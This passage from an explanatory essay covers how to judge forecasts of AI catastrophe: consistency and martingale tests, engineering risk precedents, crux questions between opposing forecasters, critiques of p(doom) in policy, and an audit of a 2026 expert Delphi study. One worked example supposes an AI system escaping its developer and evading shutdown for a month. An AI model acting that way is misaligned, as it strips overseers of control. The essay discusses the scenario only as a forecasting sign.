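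They tested models from 2024, and o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, failed the simple test of opposites more than half the time. They then compared each model's consistency with its accuracy on questions that had resolved. Consistency on a test of whether P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(A and B) had a correlation of 0.92 with accuracy on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the test of opposites, the correlation was 0.60 on the first set, but on the second set the more consistent models tended to be less accurate. Better models are probably both more consistent and more accurate, which would explain part of the correlation even if consistency does not improve accuracy.

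Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to make them more consistent with each other, to find out whether consistency itself helps. The model became more consistent on the tests they had used for the adjustment, but not reliably more consistent on other tests or more accurate. A model can also pass several of the tests by answering 50% to every question. Paleka and colleagues have since written 3,000 tests about events up to 2028, so that researchers can compare forecasters before the outcomes are known.

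Conditional questions remain difficult for AI systems. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that the best AI forecasters now match or beat top humans on ordinary questions. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse. Experts consulted for the post thought AI still trailed the best superforecasters on such questions. Estimates of AI risk usually depend on conditional answers, like Ravi's 10% if AGI arrives by 2050, so a good record on ordinary questions may not carry over to these estimates.

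### How estimates change over time

A forecaster who expects to be more worried next year should be more worried now, because today's estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later. A sequence of estimates with this property is called a martingale. The estimates can change a lot, as long as the direction of the change was not predictable from what the forecaster already knew.

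The property also limits how often estimates should rise. If someone starts at 10%, the chance that they ever reach 30% is at most one in three. Otherwise, someone who stopped updating at 30% would have an average final estimate above 10%. If a group of people all start at 10% on unrelated questions and most of them reach 30%, they probably started too low.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a test of whether people change their minds too much. They define movement as the sum of squared changes in someone's probability p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, because a rational forecaster changes their mind when they learn something, and learning makes them more certain on average.

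The proof is short. When a probability changes from p to p′, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is:

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

The expected value of p′ is p, so the expected value of the right-hand side is zero. The same is true of every later change, whatever kind of evidence arrives.

Suppose Nora's estimate of AI catastrophe follows the headlines.

| Month | Estimate | Squared change | Uncertainty |
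|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10% | | 0.09 |
| February | 30% | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| March | 10% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| April | 30% | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| May | 10% | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Nora's total movement in four months is 0.16, nearly twice the 0.09 that a rational forecaster starting at 10% in January would have expected before the question resolved. Her estimate is back where it started, so her uncertainty hasn't fallen. She may be giving each headline too much weight, then dropping it when the next one arrives.

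Four changes don't prove that Nora is updating irrationally, though. Movement can't be negative, so the chance that a rational forecaster's movement reaches 0.16 is at most 0.09/0.16, or 56%. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that for someone who starts at 10%, movement in a single series has to exceed 1.64 to reject rational updating at the 5% level. Nora would need more than 40 changes of this size. Augenblick and Rabin describe these limits as conservative, and the test is much stronger when it combines many people's forecasts on many questions.

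They applied it to more than three thousand people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, movement was 20% greater than the fall in uncertainty. People whose estimates moved a lot on one question tended to move a lot on others, so the excess seems to be partly a personal trait. In prices from a large sports-betting market, movement and the fall in uncertainty were nearly equal after they removed very rapid fluctuations.

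*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) uses the same test to examine whether excess movement depends on how informative the news is. It finds that people infer too much from weak evidence and too little from strong evidence. Estimates about 2100 may be especially prone to overinference, since most news about AI in any month is weak evidence about the rest of the century.

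The test can miss serious errors. Someone who says 0.01% every month has no movement, so the test can't detect an error in their estimate. Augenblick and Rabin also note that other tests are better at detecting a steady drift in one direction. Failing the test doesn't prove that someone misused Bayes' rule, because the equality assumes that their prior was right. A bad prior can produce excess movement on its own, and so can careless reporting. If random errors in someone's stated probabilities have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, they add 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 to the movement at each change. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the test to an AI agent, investigates this effect.

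Surveys of AI researchers seem to offer a longer record of revisions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date for human-level AI moved from 2061, in a survey published in 2018, to 2047 in the 2023 survey. It leaves open whether researchers were responding to progress or continuing an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. The martingale test can't distinguish between these explanations, because the surveys had different respondents and a median date doesn't have to behave like an average. For example, someone who gives a 51% chance to AGI in 2040 and a 49% chance to AGI in 2090 has a median date of 2040, but shifting two percentage points from 2040 to 2090 would move the median by 50 years.

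The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is more useful because the same people answer repeatedly. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters predicted, on a ten-level scale, how much AI would affect society by 2040. Level 8 means AI is the technology of the century, comparable to electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89, about where the experts had been nine months earlier.

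If the superforecasters had expected in 2025 that their estimates would rise, they should have raised them immediately. But one shared rise is weak evidence of a predictable error, because everyone saw the same news and it may have been surprising. If the superforecasters keep following the experts upwards in later surveys, surprising news will be a less plausible explanation.

The martingale property also provides a test for AI systems that act as forecasters. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, compared the belief that a language model expressed at the start of its reasoning with the one it expressed at the end. Across many questions, they fitted a straight line:

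change in belief = slope × initial belief + constant

For a rational forecaster, the slope should be zero. A slope of 0.2 would mean that when a model's initial belief is 10 percentage points higher, its change in belief is 2 points higher on average. The model's reasoning would then tend to reinforce its initial belief. He and colleagues found positive slopes across many models and several kinds of question, including forecasts of world events, and models with higher slopes tended to be less accurate. This is a reason for caution about panels of language models that reason before estimating AI risk, since longer reasoning may only strengthen a model's first answer.

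### Earlier small probabilities in engineering

Engineers have long estimated the chance of disasters that had never happened, and some of those estimates can now be checked against a record. Jackson and colleagues trace modern risk assessment to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study was the first to use fault trees and event trees on a large scale. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as a melted reactor core, and works back through the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. An event tree starts with an event such as a burst pipe and traces what could happen next, depending on whether each safety system works or fails.

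The study put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1978 a review led by the physicist Harold Lewis could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but found that its margins of error were much too small. In March 1979 a core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so the study's figure implies about one core melt. Three well-known accidents have melted cores: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. If the expected number of such accidents is one, the probability of three or more is about 8%. Fukushima had three melted cores, which brings the total to five. The probability of five or more would be 0.4% if the melts were independent, but the three at Fukushima were not, because a single tsunami disabled the cooling of all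 three reactors.

This suggests that 1 in 20,000 was too low for the world's reactors, but the study had examined only two American designs, and Chernobyl's was very different. Since the study, American commercial reactors have run for about 5,000 reactor-years with one core melt. At a rate of 1 in 20,000, the chance of at least one was about 22%, so the record is still compatible with the estimate for the kind of reactor the study described. The study was also useful beyond its headline figure, because it identified small leaks and operators' mistakes as important sources of risk. Both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island.

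The Space Shuttle gives a much clearer result. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the shuttle *Challenger*, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one. The programme lost two shuttles in 135 flights before it ended in 2011.

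| Risk per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Probability of exactly two losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00135 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 1.35 | 24% |

The shuttle's full flight record favours the engineers' figure by a factor of about 260,000. The first 25 flights, ending with the loss of *Challenger*, already favoured it by a factor of nearly 800. Even before 1986 there was reason to doubt the managers' figure, because NASA could not have afforded enough flights to demonstrate a risk that low.

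These cases show that official estimates of disaster risk can be far too low, but not how often they are. People remember them because the disasters occurred, so a fair test would also include estimates for machines that never failed.

The comparison with AI is also limited. The shuttle flew 135 times, and each flight was a trial of roughly the same kind, but there is no such series for AI catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues point out that classical risk assessment assumes engineers can identify beforehand the main ways a system might fail, which is much harder for AI systems that people use for almost anything. An AI system can also fail in a way that hides the error.

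### Signs that forecasters agree on in advance

People who disagree about AI risk over the rest of the century may still agree on what they would learn from the next few years. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describe a project that brought together 22 people with opposing views. The "concerned" participants, all subject specialists, gave a 20% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the "skeptical" ones, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most on average.

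To do this, each person has to estimate how likely the sign is to appear, what they would believe if it did, and what they would believe if it didn't. Suppose the sign is that an AI system escapes from its developer and stays active for a month despite serious efforts to shut it down. The starting estimates in this example come from the project, and the other figures are invented.

| | Concerned | Sceptical |
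|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, estimate today | 20% | 0.12% |
| Sign appears by 2030 | 50% | 2% |
| Catastrophe if the sign appears | 30% | 3% |
| Catastrophe if it doesn't | 10% | 0.06% |

Both sets of answers are coherent, because each person's estimates in the last two rows average to their estimate today when weighted by the probabilities they give to seeing and not seeing the sign. Neither person expects their own estimate to rise or fall on average, but each expects the other's to move towards theirs. Under the concerned person's probabilities, the sceptic's estimate rises on average from 0.12% today to 1.5% in 2030. Under the sceptic's probabilities, the concerned person's estimate falls on average from 20% to 10.4%.

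If the sign appears, the ratio of the concerned person's estimate to the sceptic's will fall from about 170 to 10, but the difference between them will grow from 20 percentage points to 27. If the sign doesn't appear, the difference will halve to about 10 points, while the ratio will stay almost the same. People should therefore say in advance whether they are trying to reduce the difference or the ratio.

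The choice of question can also favour one side. In this example, the concerned person's estimate would change by an average of 10 percentage points, and the sceptic's by about 0.1. The sceptic would raise their estimate 25-fold if the sign appeared, but they think the sign is so unlikely that the average change is small. A useful list needs some questions that each side considers informative, even if no single question is informative to both.

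One of the tournament's questions, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, is an example of how lopsided the evidence may be. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The answer will favour the experts' forecast by a factor of 9 if he does, but the superforecasters' by a factor of less than 1.1 if he doesn't. Either answer bears on a forecaster's estimate of extinction risk only to the extent that the estimate depends on when AGI arrives.

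Writing down beforehand how each outcome would change an estimate makes it harder for people to decide afterwards that whatever happened supports them. The two people who drew opposite conclusions from the break-ins of summer 2026 could each have recorded in advance what they would conclude from a summer without any. They would also have needed an agreed judge and exact wording, because an AI company and its critics might disagree about whether a system had "escaped". The signs most persuasive to a sceptic may appear only when AI systems are already dangerous, leaving little time to act on the new estimate.

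## Judging a published risk estimate

Governments have to decide what to do about AI before anyone can run most of these tests. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should make these decisions without using estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction. The arguments for and against their view can help readers decide what to check in any published estimate.

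### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor begin by arguing that a government has to justify limiting what people may do, and that in a liberal democracy it shouldn't rely on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A forecaster who gives odds on a horse race has no such duty, because people can ignore the odds. Their example is a restriction on open models, which developers publish for anyone to download and modify. The restriction would hurt the people and companies that benefit from open models, and they could fairly ask where the risk estimate behind it came from.

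A record of similar cases might justify a risk estimate. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might change by 20% depending on which past drivers it uses, which is good enough for setting a premium. Philip Tetlock argues that even a Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent, could be compared with failed negotiations or with countries leaving international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no reference class is perfect, but they think extinction from AI is much further from any precedent than these examples are. In their view, extinct animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents can't help us predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

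A risk estimate can also be based on a theory. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from how frequency falls with size. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests. AI has no comparable theory. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power AGI would need by comparing it with the human brain, but such estimates are shaky and have no bearing on whether people would lose control of it.

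That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times lower. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the participants' written reasons were speculation that anybody could have produced. One reason was that AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone. Another was that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

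They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Among people who work on AI safety, they say, a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment. They use the thought experiment about a forecaster who never goes below 1% to argue that track records wouldn't expose such a bias. But they don't measure any of these effects, and they deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk. They defend this omission by arguing that people cite high estimates to justify restrictions, so the burden of proof falls on those who want the restrictions.

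### What the critics answer

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI risk estimates are unreliable and lack good reasons, and they object only to using them in public policy. In the notes to the Doom Debates episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), Liron Shapira calls their essay "a simple misunderstanding of the basics of Bayesian epistemology". A Bayesian can hold a credence without a reference class or a theory, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't deny this. They largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander, whose writing on the subject Shapira recommends, that people can sensibly assign probabilities to one-off events. Someone could therefore accept everything Bayesians say about credences and still agree that these estimates shouldn't inform policy.

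Forecasters have replied that people who avoid numbers still make estimates. Words such as "negligible" and "unlikely" also express probabilities, but readers interpret them very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that a repeat of the tournament might produce different figures, but forecasters see nothing wrong with that, because estimates ought to change with new evidence. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion. That is a good argument for updating, though it doesn't show that estimates of extinction respond to evidence equally well.

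A more damaging objection is that without a reference class, a low estimate such as 0.01% is no better justified than 10%. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor assert that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which is a claim about the probability of an unprecedented event. They also have a rough idea of which figures are reasonable. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist with a p(doom) of 15%, they remarked that this was about a thousand times too high for the label, which would put the limit for a techno-optimist at around 0.015%.

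Lack of evidence isn't always reassuring. Suppose astronomers received a trustworthy message that aliens would arrive in 20 years, and we didn't know what they wanted. We would have no reference class and no good theory of how the aliens would behave, but few people would want their government to wait for either before acting.

A government can't avoid acting as though the risk had some size. Suppose a safety rule would cost $5 billion and cut the probability of a $1 trillion disaster by a fifth. If p is the probability without the rule, then on average the rule prevents p × 1/5 × $1 trillion of damage, which equals its cost when p is 2.5%. A government that judges the rule by its average costs and benefits, and rejects it, is acting as though p were below 2.5%. To make this decision, it only needs to judge whether p is above or below 2.5%.

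Narayanan and Kapoor would avoid this problem by choosing policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Better computer security at AI companies might qualify, since it also protects against ordinary theft. Such policies are the easiest to justify, but they may not be enough. A reader commented under the essay that policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high. A government that adopts only the policies that are easiest to justify is still betting that the others aren't worth their drawbacks.

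Their point about justification holds despite these objections, but it applies to both sides. A company that builds a dangerous system also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it. Governments usually put the burden of proof on drug companies, which must show that a medicine is safe before selling it. Whether AI companies should face the same requirement is a political question that forecasts can't settle.

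### Asking what a policy would change

Another comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that a policymaker needs to know how much an action would change the risk, which even an accurate forecast of the overall risk may not show. Suppose a large asteroid is heading for Earth and everyone is sure that engineers will deflect it. The probability of disaster is then close to zero, but cancelling the deflection would be a terrible mistake. For asteroids, we can instead estimate the risk if nobody acts. The commenter doubts that such a baseline exists for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making a product people will buy.

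Probabilities of AI extinction can be useful for policy, contrary to the commenter's conclusion, because a forecaster can compare two stated policies without imagining a world in which nobody does anything about safety. But the commenter's argument is a good reason to prefer a pair of conditional estimates, one for each policy, to a single p(doom). Someone who gives 20% without a certain law and 19% with it offers less support for the law than someone who gives 4% and 1%, even though the first person is far more worried.

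Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most worried people in the debate, also dislikes summarizing the risk as a single number. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces a thread in which he complains that people began exchanging p(doom) figures just as he had persuaded them to stop giving made-up dates for the arrival of powerful AI. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. Their answers would show more about how they expect events to unfold, but people would still need probabilities to decide whether a burdensome policy was worth adopting.

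### "It isn't zero, so we must act"

Cromwell's rule gives a reason not to put the risk at zero, but it doesn't determine how far above zero the risk is. Most people who argue that we must act because the risk isn't zero therefore rely on the stakes. If the stakes are finite, their argument still depends heavily on the size of the probability. If AI killed all 8 billion people alive, a 1% risk would mean 80 million expected deaths, a one-in-a-million risk would mean 8,000, and a one-in-a-trillion risk would mean 0.008.

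The size of a probability stops mattering if the stakes are infinite. Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and might bring an eternity of bliss. Any positive probability multiplied by an infinite reward is infinite, so the argument works equally well at 50% and at one in a trillion. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* points out that many religions promise bliss to believers and punishment to everyone else, so the argument gives no reason to choose one over another. Similarly, if extinction counts as an infinite loss, delaying AI also carries an infinite expected loss, because AI might have prevented extinction by some other cause.

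Narayanan and Kapoor say that this style of reasoning strongly influences people who work on AI safety. It may influence some of them, but someone who puts extinction at 10% doesn't need it to justify precautions. People buy fire insurance against much smaller risks without appealing to infinite stakes. A reader can test an argument by making the probability a million times smaller. If the conclusion stays the same, it depends only on the stakes.

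Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about cases where the stakes are finite. With billions of lives at risk, even a 1% estimate could seem to justify stopping AI development, so an error in the estimate would have serious consequences. They are right that such an estimate needs close scrutiny. But deciding whether to stop also requires estimating how much stopping would reduce the risk and what people would lose by it.

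### "Estimates vary a hundredfold, so ignore them"

Risk estimates can differ widely because they cover different events or periods, so a reader should check this first. If the estimates cover the same event and period, a hundredfold gap between two of them means that at least one is wrong by a factor of ten or more, which is a good reason not to rely on any single estimate.

Whether the gap matters depends on the decision. Suppose estimates of the $1 trillion disaster run from 0.12% to 12%. The $5 billion rule breaks even at 2.5%, so people at opposite ends of the range should disagree about it, and research that narrowed the range could be valuable. A rule that cost $100 million and did the same good would break even at 0.05%. Every estimate is above that, so everyone should support the cheaper rule even though they still disagree about the probability. A policymaker should work out the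 break-even probability first, then check whether the credible estimates fall on both sides of it.

Policymakers who ignore the estimates are left with their own guesses, which are usually no better supported. If they don't state those guesses, nobody can criticise them.

### "It has never happened, so it is negligible"

A record without disasters rules out high risks only if it is long enough. If the annual risk of an AI catastrophe had been 4.2% since 1956, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would have been about 5%. By the usual statistical standard, the 70-year record therefore excludes only annual risks above 4.2%. But an annual risk of 4.2% would make a catastrophe by 2100 about 96% likely. The record therefore couldn't rule out a risk most people would find appalling, even if the AI systems of 1956 had been as dangerous as today's.

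The absence of a past AI catastrophe doesn't support either a low or a high risk estimate. In July 1945, no nuclear weapon had destroyed a city, but two did the next month. Particle colliders had also never destroyed the Earth by 2008, and they still haven't. Since neither disaster had a precedent, people could tell the cases apart only by examining what the bomb and the collider would do.

The argument is much stronger when there have been many comparable trials. If an aircraft model has flown a million times without a particular failure, the risk of that failure is probably below 3 in a million per flight. An AI company can say something similar about a model that has answered a billion questions from the public, but not about a more capable successor that nobody has used.

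### "Good forecasters say so"

Narayanan and Kapoor would trust superforecasters over AI experts if they had to choose, because specialists forecast less accurately than people trained in forecasting in earlier research. The 2022 tournament gives that preference little support, since the two groups were about equally accurate on the questions that have resolved. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that training can't produce good forecasts where there is little evidence.

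A good record may still support part of an estimate. Suppose a forecaster with an excellent record on AI progress puts the chance of powerful AI by 2050 at 60% and the chance of catastrophe if it arrives at 5%, then multiplies them to get 3%. Her record is a reason to take the 60% seriously, but it is little evidence for the 5%. If a reader accepts the 60% but thinks the second figure could reasonably be anything from 0.05% to 50%, the total could be anything from 0.03% to 30%.

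Even a forecast of AI progress may mean less than it seems. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, more than 1,300 people on Metaculus gave a combined 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast, but thought doing well in these exams implied little about whether AI could replace workers, let alone endanger humanity.

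Agreement between forecasters can also mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that participants in a later tournament might start from the 2022 tournament's published medians, so their estimates could converge even if no one had learned more about the risk.

### An audit of the 2026 Delphi study

In June 2026, Saeri and colleagues reported that AI experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. The study is more careful than most surveys and includes enough detail for readers to check what the figure means.

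The 272 experts came from 37 countries. They answered in three rounds between September and November 2025 and could revise their answers between rounds. About 79% completed all three rounds. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, once assuming business as usual and once assuming pragmatic mitigations. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

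| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

Environmental harm and inequality also stayed above 10% with mitigations, at 12% and 11%. The risk that AI pursues goals in conflict with human ones fell by 8 percentage points to 9%, and no risk fell below 5%.

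The $100 billion threshold is much easier to reach than the word "catastrophic" suggests. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. Ordinary losses could also add up to $100 billion without a single disaster. One expert doubted that pragmatic measures could keep the harm from AI discrimination below $20 billion a year, and at that rate the total would reach $100 billion in five years. The scale also has a gap between "severe" financial losses, which end at $10 billion, and catastrophic ones, which start at $100 billion, so an expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had to choose a level that didn't fit.

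Another expert asked whether "harm" meant all the harm involving AI or only the difference from a world without AI. The expert's example was a formula for estimating kidney function that works less well for some groups, whose members then miss out on transplants. If the alternative is an expensive blood test that their insurance doesn't cover, the formula may not have made them worse off. Experts who answered this question differently could give very different figures for the same future.

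The highest-rated risk received 21.5%, close to the 20% that someone with no idea how to divide 100 points among five levels might give each one. However, the experts did not simply spread their points evenly. Equal shares would produce an average severity of 3 on the five-point scale, and this risk averaged 3.49.

A weaker pull towards equal shares would mostly affect the low figures. If equal shares had a weight of a quarter in the formula for partition dependence, an expert who thought a catastrophe impossible would still report 5%, while one whose considered answer was 22% would report 21.5%. The finding that no risk fell below 5% is therefore less reliable than the figures at the top of the table. The researchers could have measured the effect by giving some experts a scale with a different number of levels.

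Saeri and colleagues report means, and say that the experts disagreed most about how likely the extreme outcomes were. If a fifth of the experts said 80% and the rest said 7%, the mean would be 21.6%, about three times what most of them estimated.

The 24 risks overlap, so a single disaster could count several times. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that AI help with a biological weapon would plausibly count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competition between developers is on the list mainly because it makes other harms more likely.

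The chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how correlated the risks are. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the combined chance would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. But suppose there is a 20% chance that AI is very hard to manage. If it is, each risk independently has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and if it isn't, none of them causes one. Each risk still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is only about 20%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the combined probability, and they warn readers not to infer a high one, because the outcomes are probably correlated.

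The researchers sought a panel of people who study or manage harms from AI. These people know the subject, but they may have chosen it because it worried them. Some nominated themselves. Of the 826 people the researchers invited directly or through colleagues, 20% completed the survey. Only nine of the experts worked at leading AI companies. Each expert rated only the risks in their own field, where their concern may be greatest. Some results therefore depend on few people. Just 34 claimed expertise in environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10% with mitigations.

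Another panel's estimates provide a rough comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, which is about 18% over five years if the risk were the same every year. The Delphi experts gave a figure higher than 18% for dangerous capabilities alone, even though their threshold for deaths was 1 million. Their definition also included harms to democracy, rights and privacy, which may explain some of the difference. The rest may come from who took part and how the researchers worded the questions.

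Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. They call 10% a reference level and say that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it, so the count of 18 risks could easily change. Yet they argue that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, citing American guidelines for dam safety. Engineers can base estimates for dams on records of floods and past failures. Applying the same limit to a panel's beliefs about AI requires a separate argument, particularly when the "catastrophe" might be a financial loss spread over five years.

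The study meets one of Narayanan and Kapoor's demands, because the researchers published their data and many of the experts' reasons. Policymakers can examine the ways experts think harm could happen, such as an arms race between developers, without trusting the percentages. But the experts rarely explain why they chose 20% instead of 2%.

### What regulators ask for

The European Union's code of practice and California's SB 53 already call for AI developers to assess risks like these. Jackson and colleagues find that specialists don't agree on a method, so the code's phrase "state of the art" doesn't yet refer to a particular procedure.

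Developers can assess cyber risk in very different ways. One might simulate attacks and the damage they do, while another only tests whether its model can write malicious software. Jackson and colleagues regard the second approach as a measure of capability, not risk. Companies often base their limits on capability too. Many say they will add safeguards if a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone building a biological weapon, but without a number or a test, two companies could apply that limit differently to identical models.

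Even full simulations would not produce comparable results unless developers estimated the same risk. A regulator might receive one estimate of 0.5% a year and another of 2% over five years. The first is slightly higher, because 0.5% a year adds up to about 2.5% over five years. The estimates could also assume different safeguards or count different losses. A regulator could require every developer to use the same event, period and assumptions long before specialists agree on how to calculate the risk.

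Some methods avoid precise probabilities. Jackson and colleagues describe one in which assessors trace how a feature of an AI system could lead to harm, place the risk in a broad band, and record their assumptions. Bands are less precise than a figure such as 3.2%, but the evidence may not support anything more precise. A regulator still has to decide which bands are too high, and someone has to check whether different assessors would put the same risk in the same band.

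Risk estimates are difficult to check because there are few past cases to compare them with. Modellers can test a model of cyberattacks against earlier attacks, but participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop noted that sources often differ on how much damage an attack did. Incident records also seldom show whether the attackers used AI. As hackers come to use AI routinely, it will be harder to establish how much damage there would have been without it.

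A company that assesses its own product has a reason to choose the method that gives the lowest figure. Partly for this reason, Jackson and colleagues recommend independent evaluation. They also recommend tiered disclosure, in which different audiences see different amounts of detail. Some secrecy makes sense, since a detailed model of a successful attack could help an attacker. But a government that blocked the release of an AI system because of such a model might have to withhold the inputs that mattered most, and so be unable to give the public the full explanation that Narayanan and Kapoor think it owes them.
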